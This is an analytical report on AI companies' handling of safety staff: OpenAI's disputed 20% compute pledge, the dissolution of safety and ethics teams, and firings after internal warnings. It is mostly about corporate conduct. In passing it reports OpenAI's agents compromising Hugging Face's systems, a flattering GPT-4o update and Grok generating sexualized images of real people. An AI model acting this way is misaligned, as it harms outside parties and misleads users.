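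Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, emphasized rigorous testing and learning from experience. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. That is a defensible approach to AI safety, and it could explain why executives gave the chips to other work. But if they had changed their minds about the research they had promised to support, they could have said so and revised the pledge.

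The New Yorker reported in a 2026 investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, that the superalignment team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Old chips would have made the shortage worse because they take longer to run the same experiment.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, stopped working at the company. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's first days. Both accounts could be right if an early shortage grew worse. If the sixth source is right, OpenAI was giving the team too little computing power even while one of the team's leaders sat on the board.

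Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some probably resented losing the argument. They did not say how often other research teams had flex requests refused, so the refusals alone don't prove that executives singled out safety work. But executives had publicly promised this team's work a share of the company's chips, which made the refusals harder to justify.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

Five US senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources "to research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). They also asked how it would do so or, if it would not, what the real percentage was.

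Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. He gave no figure in that answer for how much of the committed computing power OpenAI had used so far.

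The original announcement supports part of this reply. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike agreed. But those teams were to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than AI safety. In the same announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to" its efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse, bias and overreliance. If Kwon's "safety efforts" include all of that, OpenAI could keep the pledge as he described it without doing any more research on controlling superintelligence. The senators had asked about "AI safety" in general, which made it easier for him to answer this way.

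Altman made a similar statement on X. According to VentureBeat, he reaffirmed that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Readers would naturally take that to mean 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, including what it bought after July 2023, which would be a far larger commitment than the original.

### How much was the pledge worth?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the readings differ. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The pledge might then be 20 units in total, or 5 a year. If OpenAI's capacity triples every year, it is 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The percentages in the table are shares of that growing capacity.

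| What the pledge might mean | Units over four years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 800 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, running for all four years | 80 | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 20 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 units in total, with 17 of them in the last year | 20 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

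The most generous reading would give the team 40 times as much computing power as the least generous. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the words "secured to date". The second reading seems the most natural, because people would normally expect a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a four-year project to leave them there.

OpenAI's computing capacity did roughly triple each year. Friar reported that it rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. Allowing for this, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed pledge would shrink as a share of the total faster than it does in the table.

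Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, its chips in late 2025 could do in about four days what the pledged fifth could do in a year, and in about 17 days what that fifth could do in four years. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge with a small share of its computing power, long after disbanding the team that most people thought the pledge was meant for.

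The growth in OpenAI's capacity is a weaker excuse for what happened to the superalignment team, which existed only during the first of the four years. If the pledge meant a fifth of the July 2023 capacity from the start, and the team was to get most of it, then giving the team 1% to 2% clearly broke the pledge. On the even schedule, the team's share would have started at 5% and fallen to about 1.7% by the end of the first year as total capacity grew. OpenAI might then have been nearly on schedule by spring 2024, depending on when and how the New Yorker's sources measured the share. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, an allocation of 1% or 2% did not break the pledge.

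Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and chips that researchers can't yet use are wasted. This could justify a small regular budget in the first year. But researchers made flex requests for particular projects, so the same argument is a poor explanation for routinely refusing those requests unless executives thought the projects were bad.

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge therefore depends on how one reads the pledge and on how much computing power other teams spent on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the July 2023 total, the amount used each year and a list of the projects it counts. The accusation that executives gave the superalignment team too little computing power is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the 20% figure. If Kahn's sources are right, executives repeatedly refused the team's requests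 while the company kept presenting the team's work as essential.

Critics could also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about the size of its commitment. Wiblin told listeners when introducing his interview that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, and the senators also left out "secured to date". Kwon could have corrected the senators in his letter. He wrote of resources OpenAI "had secured", but he didn't explain that these might by then be only a small part of what the company had.

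## Dissolving and reorganizing safety and ethics teams

OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, days after both of its leaders resigned. Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta have also closed, split up or reorganized safety or ethics teams since 2021. Staff had raised objections before several of these changes, but there is little direct evidence that leaders made the changes in response.

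Breaking up a team or moving its members to different teams counts as a response to dissent when leaders do it at least partly because of the team's objections. Ordinary restructuring can look the same from outside. Fast-growing AI companies often merge overlapping teams, cut costs and move a departed manager's staff under someone else.

Closing a safety or ethics team is more suspicious when it closely follows a dispute. Where the staff went also matters, because people who move to similar jobs inside the company can keep objecting. Other relevant facts are whether anyone kept the power to block a launch and whether the work continued under another name.

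| Team | Closed or reorganized | Known safety objection beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | February 2021 | Yes, about the risks of language models |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022 | None to the new owner |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | October 2022 to March 2023 | Yes, about image generation and chatbots |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | None |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | Yes, about Bard |
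| OpenAI, superalignment | May 2024 | Yes, about computing power and priorities |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advice about gaps, but no known dispute |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 (OpenAI denies closing it) | Complaints about rushed tests two years earlier |

### OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI's superalignment team closed after a dispute with executives. According to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), executives had refused the team's requests for computing power, and Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that he had disagreed with them about "core priorities for quite some time". In a much warmer farewell, Ilya Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically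 valuable work. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, took this to suggest that he was leaving for a personal project rather than over safety.

The order of events helps OpenAI's case. Leike and Sutskever left first, within hours of each other, and any small team that loses both its leaders so quickly needs a new arrangement. OpenAI could have appointed a successor, but it instead folded the group into its wider research. Some members moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher.

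Closing OpenAI's Superalignment team removed no formal check on products, because the team had never had the power to block a launch. But the company lost the one group that could cite the 2023 pledge and ask for the chips it had been promised. The dispute probably contributed to the closure, since Leike gave it as his reason for leaving and the team did not continue after he left. There is no evidence that executives closed the team to silence it.

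Staff departures also weakened the claim that the research would continue elsewhere. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named eight researchers who had left in addition to Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up", though he could not speak for everyone's reasons.

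Losing 14 of 30 people within months is a lot, since a group that size would lose four or five in a year at an assumed annual turnover of 15%. But this is one critic's count, and it depends on whom he considered AGI safety staff. It leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. Rival companies were also competing for these researchers. In the statement Goldman quoted, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but it did not address the numbers.

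### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The closure of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team in October 2024 looks much less like a response to dissent. Fortune (2024) described the team as working on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely, and that he felt he had done much of what he had set out to do.

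Brundage had told executives and the board where he thought OpenAI's preparations fell short. He wrote publicly that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. But he added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and he encouraged people to work there. Nothing he wrote suggests that executives closed the team because they disliked his advice.

OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and distributed everyone else among other teams. Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building, but some of the work seems to have lapsed. Rosie Campbell, who worked closely with Brundage and later testified about Microsoft's tests in India, resigned soon afterwards. She told colleagues she no longer saw a place at the company for the kind of policy research she had been doing.

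The Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments.

Accounts differ on what the team did. Platformer wrote that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission, while Ropek quoted a company description about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) called it the superalignment team's successor. That is probably misleading, because the new team was small and Brundage was handing it policy projects. It was closer to a successor to AGI Readiness, so OpenAI probably lost less technical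 research by closing it than some headlines implied.

In October 2025, Achiam publicly criticized OpenAI for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that opposed its restructuring. His criticism was not a safety objection, and nobody has shown that it led to the team's closure four months later. He stayed at OpenAI until July 2026.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in stages. Platformer obtained a recording of an executive explaining the first stage, which it reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

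The team helped product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. In a 2022 memo, it warned that Bing Image Creator could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from a named artist's work, threatening artists' livelihoods and Microsoft's reputation. The team suggested blocking living artists' names as prompts. Employees said Microsoft did not do this before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before the launch in response to the memo.

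The same month, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed", so much of the team would move to other parts of the company. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the company's harmful effects on society. "I don't think I will," Montgomery answered, saying the pressures had not changed. He said the team was "evolving" and that more of its effort would go into individual product teams.

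Five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The cut was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

This closure has the strongest documented link to the conflict between safety work and speed. According to Fortune (2023), it was easy to see the closure as the removal of "bothersome friction". But Montgomery did not say that the team had delayed anything or that the memo had annoyed anyone. Executives may simply have wanted the team's engineers and designers to work on products. That explanation fits the October transfers better than the March layoffs, when Microsoft no longer wanted the remaining staff in any role.

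Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years. Former members of the closed team replied that product staff often did not know how to apply the office's principles, and that the team's job had been to show them how. Shane Jones had difficulty getting his complaints about the same image generator to its product team, which supports their account.

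### Twitter, Meta and Google

Elon Musk laid off Twitter's machine learning ethics team in November 2022, about a week after buying the company, when he dismissed roughly half of the staff. The team had published embarrassing research on Twitter's algorithms, including evidence that they amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it studied. But it did so under the previous management, and it is not known to have raised any objections with Musk before the layoffs. Cost-cutting is enough to explain them. Unlike most of the other companies, Twitter did not claim to be moving the team's work elsewhere.

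Meta split up its Responsible AI team a year later. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. No documented dispute preceded the split. Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before putting its ideas into practice. If that report was accurate, the team's members may have lost little influence by moving.

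Google reorganized its Ethical AI group during an open conflict. After the disputed departure of Timnit Gebru, one of the group's leaders, members demanded that Google remove a vice president from their chain of command. In February 2021 Google moved the group into a new responsible AI center under another vice president, Marian Croak. The next day it dismissed the group's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. The group continued to exist, and the new structure met part of its members' demands, but it had lost its two most forceful advocates.

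Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation group in January 2024 and moving some of its staff to the trust and safety division, according to Wired. The group's reviewers had recommended blocking Bard, which Google launched ten months before the split. Their objection is well documented, but nobody has shown that it was connected to the split.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganized its safety staff again. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who would become vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, Maxwell Zeff reported for Wired. Chen wrote in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate.

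Wired reported the reorganization on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began compromising Hugging Face's systems, so it was not a reaction to that breach. Two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn them about poor monitoring, but there is no sign that the reorganization was a response to those emails either. Gizmodo raised the possibility that OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for this.

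The Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. But OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that it had "not disbanded" the team. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

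These accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mainly on whether to call it a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin pointed out that no single team now sees all the risks together. This could matter if a model is fairly good at both hacking and improving AI systems, because the combination might be more dangerous than either rating suggests. Jain could still consider the risks together, and testing continued, since OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities in September.

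Several people who had led this work left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Commercial executives left at about the same time, including Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, which makes the safety departures look less damning. One source told Axios that insiders saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to reorganize unrelated to safety objections.

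### Should safety staff have their own team?

Chen argued that the new structure would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is the companies' best argument for breaking up separate teams. Many important choices, such as which answers to reward during training, come months before a launch. A researcher on the training team can suggest changing a reward while the change is still easy to make, whereas a reviewer who first sees the finished model a week before release can do little except ask for a delay.

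Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a similar reason for moving responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind in April 2024, saying he wanted them closer to where the company builds its models. Google DeepMind also has a separate safety and alignment organization, which Anca Dragan still led in July 2026.

Separate safety and ethics teams have often had little influence. OpenAI's superalignment team couldn't get enough chips, and the Google reviewers' advice to block Bard reportedly never reached senior leaders. Thibault Sottiaux, who had authority over product development at OpenAI, moved engineers to security work on a scale that no separate safety team could have. But he did so after a breach, so his decision is little evidence of how someone in his position would respond to a warning alone.

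Critics reply that embedded safety staff report to the people whose launches they are supposed to question. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, aidatumpoint emphasized that Glaese reports to Chen. Chen is responsible for producing OpenAI's models and now also for the staff who may need to hold them back. Glaese comes from alignment research and may argue hard for caution, but Chen can overrule her. Her staff also know that managers who want to launch on time influence their pay and promotions.

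OpenAI's disputes over GPT-4o show how this can go wrong. In 2024 the testers had to ask Mira Murati, who was also responsible for the launch, for more time. A year later, consistent with Chen's argument, being close to the product helped the Model Behavior team notice the flattering update, but did not give the team the authority to stop it.

Executives might also prefer embedded staff because their warnings are less likely to be written down. Separate teams tend to put their warnings in formal memos, and Platformer noted that plaintiffs can obtain such documents in a lawsuit. An engineer who raises the same concern at a product meeting may leave no record. This makes it easier for staff to raise objections informally, but executives can also more easily deny having heard them.

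In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was laying off more than 100 people who reviewed products for privacy and other risks, and replacing much of their work with automated checks. Automated checks can apply known rules quickly and consistently, but they are less likely to catch a problem that nobody anticipated. The layoffs also leave fewer employees who could take an objection to the board.

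Musk has rejected separate safety departments. After former employees of his company xAI told The Verge in February 2026 that safety there was effectively dead, he answered that safety was everyone's job and that Tesla and SpaceX had no separate safety teams. A month earlier, CNN had reported that three senior people responsible for safety and model behavior had left xAI, and that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on its image generator. The sources were anonymous. Around that time, xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people. Making safety everyone's job did not prevent this easily foreseeable abuse, though a separate team might also have failed to, especially if Musk opposed the restrictions.

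The evidence from OpenAI since July 2026 is mixed on whether safety staff have gained influence. The company has paused training twice and delayed Astra, but the breach would have made it more cautious under almost any organizational structure. It also dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

A company can embed safety staff in its research teams and also give safety a direct line to the board. Under US banking rules, the chief risk officer of a large bank reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board, while other risk staff may work alongside traders and lenders. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the direct contact between its safety staff and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has become more important now that those staff report to research.

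## Dismissals that followed a warning, 2020 to early 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, says the company formally reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about its weak security, then cited the reprimand when it fired him in April 2024. OpenAI says it fired him for leaking. Google had already parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, and in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode". In every case the company gave a reason other than the objection. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so again that autumn when it fired three safety researchers.

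### Telling a reason from a pretext

Companies almost never admit that they removed someone for objecting, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

The timing of a dismissal is the easiest evidence of retaliation to find and probably the weakest. If an employee complains every month, any dismissal will come within a month of a complaint, whatever the reason for it. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation either, since managers can wait for an excuse. Timing is stronger evidence when managers had known for a while that the employee had broken a rule but punished it only after the employee objected.

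What managers said at the dismissal is better evidence, especially if someone wrote it down at the time. How the company treated other people who did the same thing is better still. Suppose ten researchers send drafts to friends at universities. If nine get a reminder of the rules and the tenth, who has criticized the company's security, loses her job, the drafts are probably a pretext. Whether the rule was clear also matters, because a vague rule that everyone breaks lets a manager punish anyone. A violation can therefore be a pretext even when the employee did break the rule.

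An objection can also be either the deciding cause of a dismissal, if the employee would otherwise have kept the job, or only a contributing one, if managers held it against the employee but would have fired them anyway. Under California's whistleblower law, an employee who reported suspected illegal conduct has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Many safety objections fall outside this law because they concern something dangerous but legal.

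The ratings below are for removal over dissent of any kind, which is broader than safety.

| Person | Dismissed | Company's explanation | Evidence of removal for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | December 2020 | She resigned | Strong |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google | February 2021 | She moved confidential files outside the company | Moderate that dissent contributed, weak that it decided the matter |
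| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | April 2024 | He leaked information | Moderate, but strong if his account is accurate |
| Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI | April 2024 | He leaked information | None |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | January 2026 | She discriminated against a male colleague | Weak |

### Timnit Gebru and the language model paper

Gebru and Mitchell had co-led Google's Ethical AI team for about two years when Gebru, four Google colleagues and several outside researchers wrote a paper on large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. The paper argued that AI that imitates language could hurt marginalized groups, according to Dave and Dastin (2021). It also criticized the models' environmental impact. Such models help search engines understand what users want (Fortune, 2020), so the paper's warnings applied to Google's main business.

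In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's publicity and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. She said those staff had only asked her for updates for two months. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper within about a week. Nobody would tell her who had criticized it, and her manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document.

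Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers later found that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

Both accounts may be largely true, because Gebru could have told the policy staff early and still missed the deadline for the formal review. But by Dean's own account, someone at Google had approved the paper for submission. Gaps in a paper's coverage of earlier research are normally a reason to revise it, not withdraw it. Fortune reported that Gebru's team contested Google's account. Colleagues said publicly that many Google papers went through review at similarly short notice, which would make the two-week rule a poor explanation for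 the order.

Gebru replied that she would stay only if the managers met her conditions, which included naming everyone they had consulted and telling her exactly what each person had said. At about the same time, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research group and their supporters. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them, and suggested finding ways to pressure Google from outside.

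Google refused Gebru's conditions and said it accepted her resignation. She had offered to leave only after a transition period, according to Fortune (2020), but Google ended her employment immediately. It justified this by saying that her email to the mailing list showed "behavior that is inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". An employer that is only accepting a resignation doesn't need to accuse the employee of misconduct, so it is fair to call this a dismissal.

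There is strong evidence that Google dismissed Gebru for dissent, since the company itself cited an email in which she criticized it. The evidence that it removed her for a safety objection is weaker, because the email was mostly about diversity and her ultimatum was about the review process. The paper's warnings started the dispute, but Google might well have kept her if she had withdrawn the paper quietly. Dean also had an ordinary reason to refuse her terms, because reviewers may be less frank if they expect to be named.

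### Margaret Mitchell and the copied files

Mitchell had founded the Ethical AI team and co-written the paper. She publicly criticized Gebru's dismissal and told Google in an email that the dismissal would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision". According to VentureBeat, she sent the email shortly before Google put her under investigation. She had also warned publicly that Google's new review of papers on "sensitive topics" could lead to censorship.

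Google began investigating Mitchell on 19 January 2021 and locked her out of her corporate email. A source told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. It said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company, and that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplining her.

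This is a much better reason for a dismissal than the one Google gave for Gebru's. Taking colleagues' private data is a serious breach, and the rule against it is clear. Google also said at the time that an automated security system had detected the transfer. If so, the company did not find the files by searching a critic's account.

Mitchell wrote that the team was being "increasingly punished" for its distress over Gebru's dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Google may have chosen the harshest penalty because she had become a persistent and public critic. It has not said how it treated other employees who copied files, which would help show whether her criticism contributed. On the public evidence, copying files alone is enough to explain her dismissal. She objected mainly to how Google had treated Gebru and its researchers,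 and less to the dangers of a product.

On the day it fired Mitchell, Google announced that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether its investigators thought the company had acted properly. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that Google would streamline its process for publishing research and introduce new procedures for sensitive departures. Google also tied executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals and doubled the number of personnel staff working on employee retention, according to NDTV.

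After thousands of employees protested, Dean told staff that Google should have handled Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry, though he did not apologize to her directly. The reported changes did not include a promise to let researchers publish warnings about Google's own technology.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 as one of the first members of its superalignment team. In June 2024, he gave his account of the dismissal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

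He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign agents from stealing its model weights or most important algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The directors apparently pressed executives about it. Within days he learned that the executives were very unhappy with him, and HR gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He said someone in HR told him that it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

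The following spring an OpenAI lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his opinions on AI progress, how secure AGI should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board tried to remove Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI then searched his files, spoke to some of his colleagues and fired him.

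The alleged leak was a document more than six months old. Aschenbrenner had spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. He says employees did this all the time. Before sharing the document, he had deleted a reference to a future computing cluster, and its link to some internal slides did not work for outsiders.

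When Aschenbrenner and others asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line that mentioned plans for AGI in 2027 or 2028 and the lack of a timetable for preparedness. Aschenbrenner replied that the dates were no secret, and he has a point, since the superalignment team's public four-year plan already ran to July 2027. The part about preparedness is more sensitive because it could reveal a gap in the company's plans. OpenAI could reasonably want to keep that private, though disclosing it seems a minor offense for someone the company had promoted a few months earlier.

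OpenAI also said he had not been forthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It objected to his telling outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

His most important claim is that OpenAI, when it fired him, told him the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning." In answer to a question from Patel, he said OpenAI meant the warning he had received earlier for sharing the memo.

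OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security. Her comments appear in *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

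### How much rests on Aschenbrenner's word?

OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he raised security concerns and that the company accused him of leaking. Most of the details that would support calling this a removal come only from Aschenbrenner.

| Aschenbrenner's claim | Other public evidence |
|---|---|
| He sent board members a memo about weak security | The press reported the memo, and OpenAI acknowledges that he raised concerns |
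| A major security incident prompted him to send it | Nothing that clearly identifies the incident |
| OpenAI formally warned him for going to the board | None |
| A lawyer asked about his loyalty and his opinions | None |
| The document he shared was harmless, and sharing it was normal | None that settles it, since OpenAI has not published the document |
| OpenAI told him it would only have warned him if not for the memo | None, and OpenAI denies that his concerns led to the dismissal |

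Aschenbrenner says other people also pressed OpenAI to explain the leak, so they may be able to confirm its answer. He also says he discussed the dismissal with a few dozen former colleagues and that they all thought it was insane. But they presumably heard his version, and none of them was in the room with the lawyer.

It is unclear which security incident he meant. The Times connected his memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. But OpenAI said it had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before he joined. If so, it can't be the incident he described, which happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, the transcript previously linked to the wrong incident. He may have meant a later incident that OpenAI has never disclosed, or misremembered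 the order of events. Either way, OpenAI's answer about the early 2023 breach doesn't establish whether it punished him for going to the board.

OpenAI's denial and Aschenbrenner's account may also conflict less than they seem to. The company could believe that it fired him for leaking and that it punished him more heavily because he had already been warned, as managers often do. But by his account, that warning was for sending directors a memo about a danger they were responsible for overseeing. If, without the memo, OpenAI would only have warned him for the leak, then the memo and the leak were both necessary causes of his dismissal.

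The lawyer's questions also support Aschenbrenner, if he reported them accurately. Someone investigating a leak has good reason to ask which outsiders an employee talks to, but not what the employee thinks about the government's role in AGI. Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI found the document only when it went through his files, after questioning him. This suggests the company had doubts about him before it found the offense.

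Those doubts may have had causes other than the memo. OpenAI's leaders had survived an attempt to remove Altman only a few months before, and Ilya Sutskever, who led Aschenbrenner's team, had voted to remove him. The leaders may have wanted Aschenbrenner gone because they considered him disloyal, regardless of his views on security. He had also questioned whether OpenAI should build AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. If his general opposition was the real reason, OpenAI dismissed him for dissent, but the security memo may have been only part of the cause.

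Aschenbrenner's manner may also have counted against him. He admitted to Patel that he had annoyed people and had not always been diplomatic. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman, for *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...* (2025), that Aschenbrenner had been willing to anger senior people "to a degree I found alarming". Goldman also reported that two people had overheard Aschenbrenner tell the head of another AI company how many chips OpenAI had. Both men deny this, and the alleged conversation was unrelated to the stated reason for the dismissal. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, remembered him more favorably, as someone who took responsibility for a stalled project and pushed it forward.

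Aschenbrenner also had something to gain from the publicity. Around the time of the interview, he published a long essay about AGI and launched an investment fund based on its predictions. A story about being fired for warning of Chinese espionage could help promote both. Still, he gave specific, checkable details, including the words OpenAI allegedly used, and the company has not publicly disputed most of them individually. OpenAI's later security failures make his general warning more credible but are weak evidence about why it fired him.

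OpenAI could resolve much of this by releasing the personnel warning and the shared document, with his consent. It could also say what happened to other employees who had sent similar drafts to outsiders. If they kept their jobs, the leak would look like a pretext.

### Pavel Izmailov

OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov at the same time as Aschenbrenner, also for alleged leaking. The Information reported both dismissals in April 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had previously been on the safety team. He is not publicly known to have raised a safety objection, so there is no basis for calling his dismissal a removal.

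Izmailov's case matters for judging Aschenbrenner's. If Izmailov was fired for a similar leak without having raised a warning, leaking alone was enough to get someone fired, and Aschenbrenner's security memo probably made less difference. The comparison means little if Izmailov's leak was much more serious. The Information could not establish what either man had leaked, and OpenAI has not published the details of Izmailov's case.

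The two dismissals also came soon after Altman regained his seat on the board. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. The dismissals could have been a purge of the safety team, although Izmailov had moved to other work by then. A hunt for leakers would explain both just as well.

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed ChatGPT's adult mode and reportedly doubted that the company could keep its erotic material away from teenagers. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after she took a leave of absence.

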